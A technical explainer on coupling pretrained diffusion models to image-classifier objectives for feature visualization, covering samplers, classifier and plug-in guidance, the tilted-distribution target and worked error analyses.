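# Coupling a pretrained diffusion model to an image classifier's objective for visualization

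## Activation maximization, diffusion models and the places where they can be joined

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network computes many layers of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the class scores, and training determines what those numbers respond to. One way to find out what a number responds to is activation maximization, which searches for an image that makes that number large. Without a constraint to keep the image natural, the search tends to end in patterns that look like noise. A diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn random noise into realistic pictures, can provide that constraint, and it can be joined to the classifier in several places without retraining either network.

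Here, a unit is any scalar output of the classifier that we want to visualize. It can be a class logit (the class score before normalization into probabilities), a neuron, a channel, or a sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero. The classifier objective $s(x)$ is the number that the image $x$ should make large.

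For class outputs there is a choice of $s$, and it matters. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field before diffusion models, give the example of two similar antelopes: an image that maximizes the "hartebeest" logit is likely to excite the "impala" logit too, sometimes more strongly. The log-probability avoids this. If $a_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $\pi_j$ the probability of class $j$, its gradient is

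$$\nabla_x \log \pi_i = \nabla_x a_i - \sum_j \pi_j \nabla_x a_j ,$$

so each step also pushes down whichever rivals are currently strong. The plain probability has the same gradient multiplied by $\pi_i$, which is close to zero at the start of a search, just when a large gradient would help.

Nguyen and colleagues list several reasons to synthesize an image rather than search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite the unit most. The collection may lack the informative images, and a photograph contains too many things at once. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible.

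### Gradient ascent on bare pixels

The simplest search starts from a random image and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\, \nabla_x s(x_k),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. The computation is the same backpropagation that trains networks, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels move.

Activation maximization can strongly excite a unit without producing an image that people recognize. Nguyen and colleagues show an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The final image excites the unit strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency texture. Starting from a photograph gives an adversarial example instead. For instance, a slightly changed picture of a school bus still looks like a school bus but gets the label "ostrich".

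A little arithmetic shows where this comes from. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Move every value by the same small amount $\delta$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and to first order the objective rises by

$$\delta \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \right| .$$

Each value still changes by only $\delta$, but the gain adds up over 150,528 terms. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated in natural images, but nothing in that sum makes them change together. So the ascent finds adversarial directions, changes that raise the objective without changing what a person sees, long before the objective pushes it towards an image of a pepper.

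The problem is worse in newer networks. For *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used a standard method that already favours low frequencies to make ten visualizations of each ImageNet class in a vision transformer. The averaged Fourier spectra had much more high-frequency energy than those of natural images, which they did not observe in older networks such as VGG. They connected the patterns to adversarial sensitivity, since networks trained to resist adversarial examples show fewer of them. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still reports repetitive patterns and artifacts from the usual methods on modern architectures.

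Before diffusion models, researchers constrained the search with hand-made regularizers: penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring, applying random shifts and rotations, and fixing Fourier magnitudes at values typical of natural images. Others trained a generator network and searched over its input code, so that every candidate was an image the generator could produce.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

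A diffusion model starts from a process that destroys images. Take a clean image $x_0$ and mix it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, I).$$

The index $t$ runs from 0 to $T$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) uses a schedule with $T = 1000$. At the halfway step, the image has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise has a weight of 0.96. At the last step, the image's weight is under 0.01, so $x_T$ is practically indistinguishable from pure noise.

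The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. Each training step draws an image, a noise level $t$ and a noise pattern $\epsilon$, combines them into $x_t$, and adjusts the weights to reduce $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. Many different clean images could have produced the same $x_t$, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average noise over all of them, $\mathbb E[\epsilon \mid x_t]$.

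That average is worth more than it seems. Write $p_t$ for the density of noisy images at level $t$. It is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each shrunken clean image, and differentiating the logarithm of the mixture gives

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t) = -\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0}{1-\bar\alpha_t} \,\Big|\, x_t\right] = -\frac{\mathbb E[\epsilon \mid x_t]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} \approx -\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

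The left-hand side is the score function, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. (It is unrelated to the classifier's score $s(x)$.) So a network trained only to remove noise also estimates the gradient of a log-density, which activation maximization on bare pixels lacks.

Solving the noising formula for $x_0$, with the predicted noise in place of the real one, gives the predicted clean image:

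$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

$\hat x_0$ too approximates an average, taken over all clean images that $x_t$ could have come from. Near the end of sampling, the range of possible images is narrow and $\hat x_0$ looks like a finished picture, but near the start it is blurry. Dividing by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ also magnifies any error in the noise prediction, by a factor of about 3.4 at the halfway step of the schedule above and nearly 160 at the noisiest one. Several of the methods below evaluate a classifier on $\hat x_0$, so both the blur and the magnified error affect them.

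Reverse sampling starts from pure noise $x_T$ and walks back to $t=0$. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote one update that covers a whole family of samplers:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0(x_t) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t\,\xi_t .$$

Each step jumps to the predicted clean image and then puts back enough noise to reach the next, slightly lower noise level. Part of that noise is the noise the denoiser has just predicted, and part is a fresh random draw $\xi_t$; the number $\sigma_t$ sets the proportion. (Song and colleagues write $\alpha_t$ for what Ho and colleagues write as $\bar\alpha_t$, which matters when comparing their formulas.) With

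$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(1 - \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\right)$$

the update becomes the stochastic sampler of Ho and colleagues, known as DDPM. With $\sigma_t = 0$ it becomes DDIM, which has no randomness after the first draw. All members of the family use the same trained denoiser, and they can skip noise levels; Song and colleagues report good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM.

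Under DDIM the starting noise $x_T$ uniquely determines the final image, as *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) also stresses. The sampler is then a differentiable function from $x_T$ to an image, so one can search over $x_T$, much as earlier work searched over a generator's input code. Song and colleagues also noticed that runs of different lengths from the same starting noise share high-level features, which helps such a search.

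Most large image models add a compression stage. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) proposed training the diffusion model in a smaller space that preserves what people perceive. An encoder maps an image to a latent array $z$, noising and denoising happen on $z$, and a decoder $D$ turns the final latent into pixels in one pass, $x = D(z_0)$. Stable Diffusion 2.1 base, for example, works on latents of 4 by 64 by 64 numbers (*Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks*, 2025), which is 16,384 values for an image with 786,432. The classifier still takes pixels as input, so any gradient from it to the latent has to pass through the decoder. This uses more memory and adds another network whose weaknesses the search can exploit.

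The last ingredient is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They trained a single denoiser both with a condition $c$, such as a class label, and without one, by deleting the condition at random during training. At sampling time they combine the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

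A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever the condition changes, and gives cleaner but less varied images. Despite the name, the formula does not involve the classifier under study. Text-to-image models usually use this method, so the "natural images" they provide for visualization are the images they make for one prompt at one value of $w$. If the prompt names the class, the model will put that class into the picture regardless of what the classifier computes.

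### The target that the methods share

Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of images that the diffusion model produces. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines images that excite the unit but stay natural as samples from a distribution $q$. This $q$ is the distribution closest to $p$ among all those whose mean activation $\mathbb E_q[s(x)]$ reaches a required level $m$. The paper measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb E_q[\log (q/p)]$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $q$ puts weight where $p$ has little. It uses this definition to derive the sampler for internal features that a later section covers.

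The solution is the tilted distribution

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb E_p\!\left[e^{\beta s(x)}\right],$$

for some $\beta \ge 0$. The proof is short. For any candidate $q$, substitute the definition of $q_\beta$ into the divergence between the two:

$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \beta\,\mathbb E_q[s] + \log Z(\beta).$$

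Rearranging this and applying the requirement $\mathbb E_q[s] \ge m$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \ge \beta m - \log Z(\beta)$ for every admissible $q$. The tilted distribution $q_\beta$ reaches this bound when $\beta$ makes its mean activation equal to $m$. It is the only distribution that does, because $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$ is zero only for $q = q_\beta$.

The scalar $\beta$ can be found by bisection, because the mean activation under $q_\beta$ never decreases as $\beta$ grows. This mean is the derivative of $\log Z(\beta)$, and the second derivative is the variance of $s$ under $q_\beta$, which is never negative. If $m$ is no higher than the average activation on ordinary images, then $\beta = 0$ and the solution is $p$ itself.

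If the unit's activation on ordinary images follows a standard normal distribution, then under $q_\beta$ it follows a normal distribution with mean $\beta$ and the same spread, and the divergence from $p$ is $\beta^2/2$. A mean activation three standard deviations above the ordinary mean therefore gives a divergence of 4.5 nats, and six standard deviations gives 18. Because each further unit of activation moves the images further from natural ones than the last, methods should be compared only after each is tuned to the same activation, $s$.

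The obvious alternative is a cutoff, which keeps the natural images with $s(x)$ above a threshold and discards the rest, roughly as a search through a photograph collection does. Zhou and colleagues prove that at equal mean activation the cutoff is never closer to $p$ than the tilt by this measure. They also compared the distributions directly in a two-dimensional toy problem, with the mean activation set to 7. They measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The cutoff distribution was 0.62 from $p$, and the tilted distribution was 0.51 from it.

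When the objective is a class log-probability, $s(x) = \log p(y \mid x)$, and $\beta = 1$, the tilted distribution $q_\beta$ is proportional to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, so by Bayes' rule it is the distribution of images of class $y$. Raising $\beta$ above 1 favours images that the classifier assigns to $y$ with more confidence.

### Many samples or one best image

A method can either draw samples from the tilted distribution or search for its most probable image, the maximizer of $\log p(x) + \beta s(x)$. In high dimensions, these two approaches can produce completely different images.

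The simplest case is an "image" of 150,528 independent standard normal values. The most probable single image is all zeros, a flat grey, but practically every sample is static, at a distance of about 388 from that grey. Real image distributions have far more structure, but the peak of their density can also be unlike anything they produce. Zhou and colleagues make this criticism of activation maximization in general, which they describe as finding super-stimuli, images with extreme activation that are atypical of natural ones.

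Nguyen and colleagues had already put both options into one update rule, which climbs the log-probability of the class and the log-density of images while adding a little noise:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta_1 \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x_k) + \eta_2 \nabla_x \log p(x_k) + \text{noise}.$$

When the step sizes and noise are suitably matched, the rule draws samples. Without the noise, it climbs to a nearby peak. Removing the density term as well leaves only the gradient ascent on raw pixels that produced the unrecognizable pepper.

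Samples have a second advantage when a unit responds to more than one thing. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit in CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces. Repeated maximization from different random starts often converges to similar images, so it may well show only one of the two. A set of samples should show both, in proportion to how common each is and how strongly it activates the unit. But maximization is the right tool for finding how strongly the unit can be activated, and it is often easier to run.

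Adversarial patterns are possible under both options. The tilted distribution favors a change to an image if the gain in $\beta s(x)$ exceeds the loss in $\log p(x)$, and as $\beta$ grows, this depends almost entirely on the activation. A change too faint for the diffusion model to penalize barely lowers $\log p(x)$, so even a small $\beta$ can favor it. Guided samplers do encounter such adversarial directions.

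Fel and colleagues object that with a learned prior it is impossible to separate what the classifier contributes to the picture from what the generative model contributes, and Görgün and colleagues repeat the point. The objection is fair, but the tilted distribution at least shows where the prior enters. At $\beta = 0$ the samples are the diffusion model's own, and a researcher can compare them with tilted samples started from the same noise to see what the classifier objective changed. That comparison can't recover what the prior suppresses. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that matters to the network but looks unnatural. A classifier's reliance on an odd texture, for example, would be worth finding, but the prior could hide it.

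### Classifier guidance, and why it needs another classifier

To sample from the tilted distribution with a diffusion model, the sampler needs the score function of its noisy version. Apply the noising formula to images from $q_\beta$ instead of $p$, and the new score function is

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log q_{\beta,t}(x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb E\!\left[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_t\right].$$

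The denoiser supplies the first term. The second requires averaging over every clean image that $x_t$ could have come from, which is intractable at every step for a real classifier.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, avoided it by training. When $\beta = 1$ and $s$ is the log-probability of class $y$, the average is simply $p(y \mid x_t)$, the probability that a noisy image came from a picture of class $y$. A classifier can learn that directly from noised images with their labels. Such a noise-aware classifier has a meaningful gradient at every sampling step. The stochastic sampler normally draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$; classifier guidance moves the mean to

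$$\mu + \beta\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

This follows from approximating the log-probability as linear over the short distance of one step, because multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only shifts the Gaussian. Guidance for DDIM instead subtracts $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the gradient from the noise prediction.

Their experiments needed a gradient scale well above 1. With an unconditional ImageNet model and a scale of 1, the classifier gave the final images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, yet the images did not look like that class. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images generated for the corgi class looked like corgis. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the feature statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), fell from 33.0 to 12.0. The images also became less varied,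 with recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, falling from 0.65 to 0.44. The theory is less exact at that scale, because raising $p(y\mid x_t)$ to the tenth power is not the same as averaging the tenth power of $p(y \mid x_0)$ over the possible clean images.

Classifier guidance produced better images, but it doesn't work for studying an existing classifier. Ho and Salimans note that it's generally not possible to plug in a pretrained classifier, because the classifier has to be trained on noisy data. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier was the downsampling half of a diffusion network with a new output layer. It has no counterpart to, say, channel 212 of a particular ResNet, so it can't show what that channel responds to. Even retraining the same ResNet on noisy images would change its weights, and therefore the units under study.

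The remaining couplings therefore keep the original, noise-unaware classifier and apply it to images it can process, namely a predicted clean image, a finished sample, or the image under optimization. The table includes noise-aware guidance for comparison. For latent diffusion models, the gradient must also pass through the decoder wherever the search changes a latent.

| Coupling | Variable that changes | Where the classifier is evaluated | What the gradient passes through |
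|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware classifier guidance | Noisy image $x_t$, at each step | $x_t$ itself | The retrained classifier |
| Plug-in guidance | Noisy image $x_t$, at each step | Predicted clean image $\hat x_0(x_t)$ | Classifier, then the denoiser once |
| Universal guidance | $x_t$, and also $\hat x_0$ directly | Predicted clean image | Classifier and denoiser for changes to $x_t$; classifier alone for changes to $\hat x_0$ |
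| Latent optimization | Starting noise $x_T$, sometimes the conditioning | Final image | Classifier, then every sampling step |
| Score distillation as a regularizer | Pixels of the image | The image itself | Classifier; the denoiser's error adds a second push, usually without backpropagation through the denoiser |

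## Steering each sampling step with a gradient taken on the predicted clean image

At every sampling step, plug-in guidance runs the ordinary classifier on the predicted clean image $\hat x_0(x_t)$ and uses the gradient to steer the sampler.

The idea comes from image restoration. Chung and colleagues introduced diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) in 2022 to recover an image from a blurred, noisy or incomplete measurement $y$ of it. For that the sampler needs the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x_t)$, which is intractable. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (2026), which sets several approximations side by side, gives the DPS one as

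$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t) \approx \nabla_{x_t} \log p\big(y \mid \hat x_0(x_t)\big).$$

Replacing the log-likelihood with $\beta s$ lets us visualize a unit. Zhou and colleagues did this for sparse autoencoder features and called the resulting method EnergyDPS.

### One guided step

1. Run the denoiser on $x_t$ to get the noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$.
2. Compute $\hat x_0(x_t)$ from it.
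3. Run the classifier on $\hat x_0$ and read off $s(\hat x_0)$.
4. Backpropagate from $s$ through the classifier to $\hat x_0$, then through the denoiser to $x_t$. If $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the prediction, the matrix of derivatives of $\hat x_0$ with respect to $x_t$, this yields $g_t = J_t^\top \nabla_{\hat x_0} s(\hat x_0)$.
5. Take the ordinary sampling step to some $x'_{t-1}$, reusing the noise prediction, and then add the scaled gradient: $x_{t-1} = x'_{t-1} + \zeta_t\, \beta\, g_t$.

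Compared with ordinary sampling, the step adds a forward and a backward pass through the classifier and a backward pass through the denoiser.

If $\beta g_t$ were exactly the missing part of the score function, the DDPM sampler would need a step size of $\zeta_t = (1-r_t)/\sqrt{r_t}$, with $r_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$. On the 1000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, that is about 0.02 at the noisiest step, 0.01 halfway and 0.0001 at the last. A constant $\zeta$ therefore gives the last step, relative to the first, about 200 times as much weight as this formula gives. In practice, people tune the step size. Zhou and colleagues kept the settings from image restoration and chose a guidance rate of 0.1. The $\beta$ in the code is then no longer the $\beta$ of the tilted distribution, which is another reason to compare runs by the activation they reach.

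With a latent diffusion model, step 2 yields a predicted clean latent $\hat z_0$, step 3 evaluates $s(D(\hat z_0))$, and step 4 backpropagates through the classifier, the decoder and the denoiser. *Enhancing Image Layout Control with Loss-Guided Diffusion Models* (2024) puts the runtime and memory of loss guidance in such a model at about twice those of plain sampling. Its loss is a function of the noisy latent itself, so the decoder and the classifier add further runtime and memory. According to the paper, guidance favours low-loss samples as long as the latents don't move too far from those the model normally encounters.

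### The exact correction and the single point that replaces it

The exact correction stated earlier follows from the density of noised images from the tilted distribution,

$$q_{\beta,t}(x_t) = \int p(x_t \mid x_0)\, \frac{p(x_0)\,e^{\beta s(x_0)}}{Z(\beta)}\, dx_0 = \frac{p_t(x_t)}{Z(\beta)}\; \mathbb E\!\left[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \mid x_t\right],$$

where the second equality is Bayes' rule, $p(x_t\mid x_0)\,p(x_0) = p_t(x_t)\,p(x_0\mid x_t)$. Take logarithms and differentiate. The first factor gives the ordinary score function, $Z(\beta)$ drops out, and what remains is the exact correction, which plug-in guidance approximates by evaluating $s$ at the average image:

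$$\nabla_{x_t} \log \mathbb E\!\left[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \mid x_t\right] \;\approx\; \nabla_{x_t}\, \beta s\big(\mathbb E[x_0 \mid x_t]\big).$$

The left side evaluates the classifier's objective on each possible clean image and averages the exponentials. The right side averages the images first, then evaluates the objective on the result. According to *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024), taking the expectation inside the loss is what lets guidance use an off-the-shelf network made for clean data.

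The sampler also uses the network's $\hat x_0$ in place of the true mean $\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]$, which isn't available. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) lists this as a second, separate approximation. A better denoiser reduces this second error but not the first. *Imaginative Generative AI* (2026) also separates the two errors, in a theorem that bounds the distance between the final samples and their target by the mismatch in the starting noise, the error in the score function and the error in the guidance. Taking a finite number of steps adds a further error.

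Zhou and colleagues prove that a sampler with the exact correction, started from the right noisy distribution, produces the tilted distribution. The proof doesn't cover the plug-in step that EnergyDPS takes, although they cite the proof to present EnergyDPS as a faithful sampler. They concede that the method trades exactness for generality. As an alternative, they considered contrastive energy prediction, which trains a network to predict the exact correction from $x_t$. This would need a new network for every feature and every $\beta$, which is impractical for a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features.

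An expansion to second order shows when the error is large. Write $\Sigma_t$ for the covariance of the possible clean images given $x_t$, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $s$ at $\hat x_0$. Then

$$\log \mathbb E\!\left[e^{\beta s(x_0)}\mid x_t\right] \approx \beta s(\hat x_0) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma_t) + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla s^\top \Sigma_t \nabla s .$$

Plug-in guidance keeps only the first term. The two terms it drops shrink as the noise disappears and $\Sigma_t$ goes to zero, and the last one grows with the square of $\beta$. Dropping them causes error only to the extent that they depend on $x_t$, because a constant has no gradient.

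### The error in one dimension

Let an "image" be a single number with prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$. The noisy value $x_t$ then also has variance 1, and $\bar\alpha$ is the share of that variance due to the signal. Given $x_t$, the clean value is normal with mean $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x_t$ and variance $1-\bar\alpha$.

For a linear objective $s(x) = cx$, the exact log-average is $\beta c\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x_t + \tfrac12\beta^2c^2(1-\bar\alpha)$. The second term doesn't depend on $x_t$, so the gradient is $\beta c\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$. Plug-in guidance gives the same gradient, so it is exact in this case.

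Now let the objective have a preferred value $a$, so that $s(x) = -(x-a)^2/2$, with weight $\beta = k$. The Gaussian integral gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log\mathbb E\!\left[e^{k s(x_0)}\mid x_t\right] = -\,\frac{k\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x_t - a\big)}{1+k(1-\bar\alpha)} .$$

The plug-in gradient is the numerator alone, so it is too strong by the factor $1+k(1-\bar\alpha)$. With $k=9$, this factor is 9.1 early in sampling, at $\bar\alpha=0.1$, and 1.9 at $\bar\alpha=0.9$. Early on, the clean value is still mostly undetermined, and much of the distance between $a$ and the current average may close without any correction. The exact correction accounts for this, but the plug-in gradient does not, because it treats the average as the finished image.

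If the sampler uses the theoretical step size and very small steps, one can solve for the final distribution of the samples. For $k=9$:

| Guidance and sampler | Mean of the samples | Variance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact correction, DDPM or DDIM | $0.90\,a$ | 0.10 |
| Plug-in guidance, DDPM | $1.00\,a$ | 0.056 |
| Plug-in guidance, DDIM | $1.18\,a$ | 0.0001 |

DDPM draws fresh noise at each step, so its later, more accurate steps can partly undo what the early ones did. DDIM is deterministic and lacks this correction. It overshoots even the preferred value, and its samples are practically identical. If plug-in guidance with a deterministic sampler produces twenty similar pictures, the similarity may therefore come from the sampler and is not good evidence that the unit responds to only one thing.

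The exactness for linear objectives also depends on the Gaussian prior. Real images come in distinct kinds. Let $x_0$ be $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, let $s(x)=x$, and let $\rho$ be the probability of $+1$ given the current $x_t$. Dividing the exact correction by the plug-in one gives

$$\frac{\sinh\beta}{\beta\left[\rho e^{\beta} + (1-\rho)e^{-\beta}\right]} .$$

For $\beta = 3$ and $\rho = 0.5$ this is 0.33, so plug-in guidance is three times too strong while the final image is still undetermined. At $\rho=0.01$ it is about 13, so the plug-in gradient is far too weak. An outcome with a 1% chance hardly changes the average image, but it dominates the average of the exponentials. The two corrections add up to the same total over all values of $x_t$, but plug-in guidance distributes that total wrongly among them.

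That second failure matters for visualization because the interesting units often respond to something rare. A rectified neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature is exactly zero on most images. If the unit is zero on the blurred average and stays zero when that image changes slightly, the plug-in gradient is also zero, even when some of the clean images still possible at that step would activate the unit strongly.

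Zhou and colleagues also ran EnergyDPS on their two-dimensional toy problem, where the score function has a closed form and the denoiser therefore has no error. At matched mean activation, its samples stayed closer to the prior than the top-scoring points of a random pool or the results of regularized optimization. This is encouraging, but the regularized optimization was a weak baseline because its regularizer simply rewarded a large second coordinate. Zhou and colleagues also didn't measure how close the samples came to the tilted distribution, which is where the plug-in error would show.

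### Blurred predictions and drift under strong guidance

At the noisiest steps, $\hat x_0$ is so blurry that a classifier trained on sharp photographs can extract little information from it. *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (2023) attributes part of the gradient error to the mismatch between this one-step prediction and the final image. The paper proposes denoising from $x_t$ to a clean image in $n$ deterministic steps and evaluating the objective on that image. The result is sharper because a deterministic sampler produces one possible image instead of a blend of them.

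The $n$-step prediction is still a single point. The one-step average already has the smallest mean squared distance to the possible clean images, so the improvement comes from better matching the particular image this run is heading toward. Each guided step requires $n$ denoiser evaluations and a gradient through all of them, and the paper applies guidance at only some of the sampling steps.

Strong guidance can also push $x_t$ away from the noised natural images the denoiser was trained on, making both its noise prediction and its $\hat x_0$ unreliable. The best measurement of this drift among the work covered here comes from classifier-free guidance. In *CACFG*, Collins, Vice and colleagues (2026) tracked the length of the predicted clean latent during sampling. At a guidance weight of 7.5, 40% of sampling paths exceeded a limit that should hold for 95% of encoded images. They attribute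 this to guidance having no limit on how far it can move the prediction, and their method confines the prediction to a ball whose radius changes during sampling. The 40% figure may not carry over to classifier gradients, but plug-in guidance also has no built-in limit.

Several controls add little computation. Zhou and colleagues skip guidance at any step where the activation $s(\hat x_0)$ exceeds a set cap. Another option, from work on classifier-free guidance that Collins and colleagues review, is to guide only at intermediate noise levels, on the view that early guidance commits the image to a few outcomes too soon and late guidance changes little. The claim about early guidance fits the one-dimensional example, where the plug-in gradient is most exaggerated early.

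The gradients also fluctuate from step to step. *Adaptive Moments are Surprisingly Effective for Plug-and-Play Diffusion Sampling* (2026) observes that the guided update amounts to gradient descent on the guidance loss, with one step per noise level, and stabilizes it with adaptive moments, a standard tool for noisy gradient descent. The method keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This requires storing two extra arrays the size of $x_t$ but no extra network passes. For unit visualization, however, rescaling the gradient discards information about how strongly the unit responds and further loosens the link between $\beta$ and the tilted distribution.

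### Keeping or skipping the denoiser's Jacobian

*Imaginative Generative AI* distinguishes a chain-rule variant from a direct-injection variant. The chain-rule variant includes $J_t$, so it needs a backward pass through the denoiser, which takes a lot of compute. The direct-injection variant avoids this pass by taking the gradient with respect to $\hat x_0$ and using it unchanged as a direction for $x_t$.

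What the Jacobian contributes is quite specific. The probability of a clean image given $x_t$ depends on $x_t$ through a factor $\exp\!\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0^\top x_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$, up to normalization. Differentiating the mean of such a distribution yields its covariance, so for a perfect denoiser

$$J_t = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\Sigma_t .$$

Backpropagating through the denoiser therefore multiplies the classifier's gradient by the covariance of the images that are still possible given the noisy input. This preserves the gradient's components along directions in which those images differ and nearly removes the components along directions in which they agree. Suppose natural images follow a Gaussian prior with variance 1 along some smooth change of shape and variance 0.0001 along a fine checkerboard pattern. At $\bar\alpha = 0.5$, the Jacobian passes 5,000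 times as much of the gradient along the first direction as along the second. The ratio falls to about 100 at $\bar\alpha = 0.99$ and to 2 at $\bar\alpha = 0.9999$, the last step of the usual schedule. So the chain-rule variant filters out adversarial directions well early in sampling but hardly at all by the end, while direct injection doesn't filter them at any step.

He, Murata and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion*, skip the Jacobian and try to replace the filter. Their shortcut changes the predicted clean image directly,

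$$\hat x_0 \leftarrow \hat x_0 + c_t\, \nabla_{\hat x_0} s(\hat x_0),$$

with a step size $c_t$, and then takes the ordinary sampling step from the changed prediction. The justification assumes that clean images lie on a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, the "manifold" of the title. If the gradient runs along that surface, the next noisy image lands where noised natural images normally lie.

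A classifier's pixel gradient generally doesn't run along the surface, so He and colleagues use a pretrained autoencoder to limit the changes to those a decoder can produce. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) applies the method to a latent diffusion model and points out that such a model already includes an autoencoder. It also notes that the guarantee assumes the surface is a flat subspace. He and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 3.8 times over their baselines at the same number of steps.

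The autoencoder's filter is the same for every image and noise level, while the covariance in $J_t$ is specific to $x_t$. A decoder can also produce fine texture that would be implausible in the current image, so a gradient that stays within the decoder's range can still be adversarial. Keeping the Jacobian is safer when memory allows.

### Averaging over several guesses

The other way to reduce the error is to approximate the average itself. *Loss-Guided Diffusion Models for Plug-and-Play Controllable Generation* (2023) finds that point estimates get the scale of the guidance badly wrong, as in the quadratic example above, and replaces the single point with several random guesses. In the notation used here, and with the stand-in distribution that *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* gives for this method, the guesses are

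$$x^{(i)} = \hat x_0(x_t) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\xi_i, \qquad \xi_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I),\quad i=1,\dots,K,$$

and the guidance is

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K e^{\beta s(x^{(i)})} = \beta\sum_{i=1}^K w_i\,\nabla_{x_t}s(x^{(i)}), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\beta s(x^{(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s(x^{(j)})}} .$$

Guesses that score higher on the classifier's objective get more weight. Each step takes $K$ forward and backward passes through the classifier, and through the decoder if there is one. It takes only one of each through the denoiser, because all the guesses share the same $\hat x_0$.

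In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the stand-in is the true distribution of the clean value, so the method becomes exact as $K$ grows. For images the stand-in is crude, because the guesses differ from $\hat x_0$ by independent noise in every pixel, whereas real alternatives would differ in shape, pose and background. At the halfway step of the usual schedule, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.96, on a scale where pixel values run from $-1$ to 1. A classifier that was not trained on noisy images must then evaluate heavily noised pictures, which plug-in guidance was supposed to avoid. A smaller noise level reduces this problem but moves the method back towards the point estimate.

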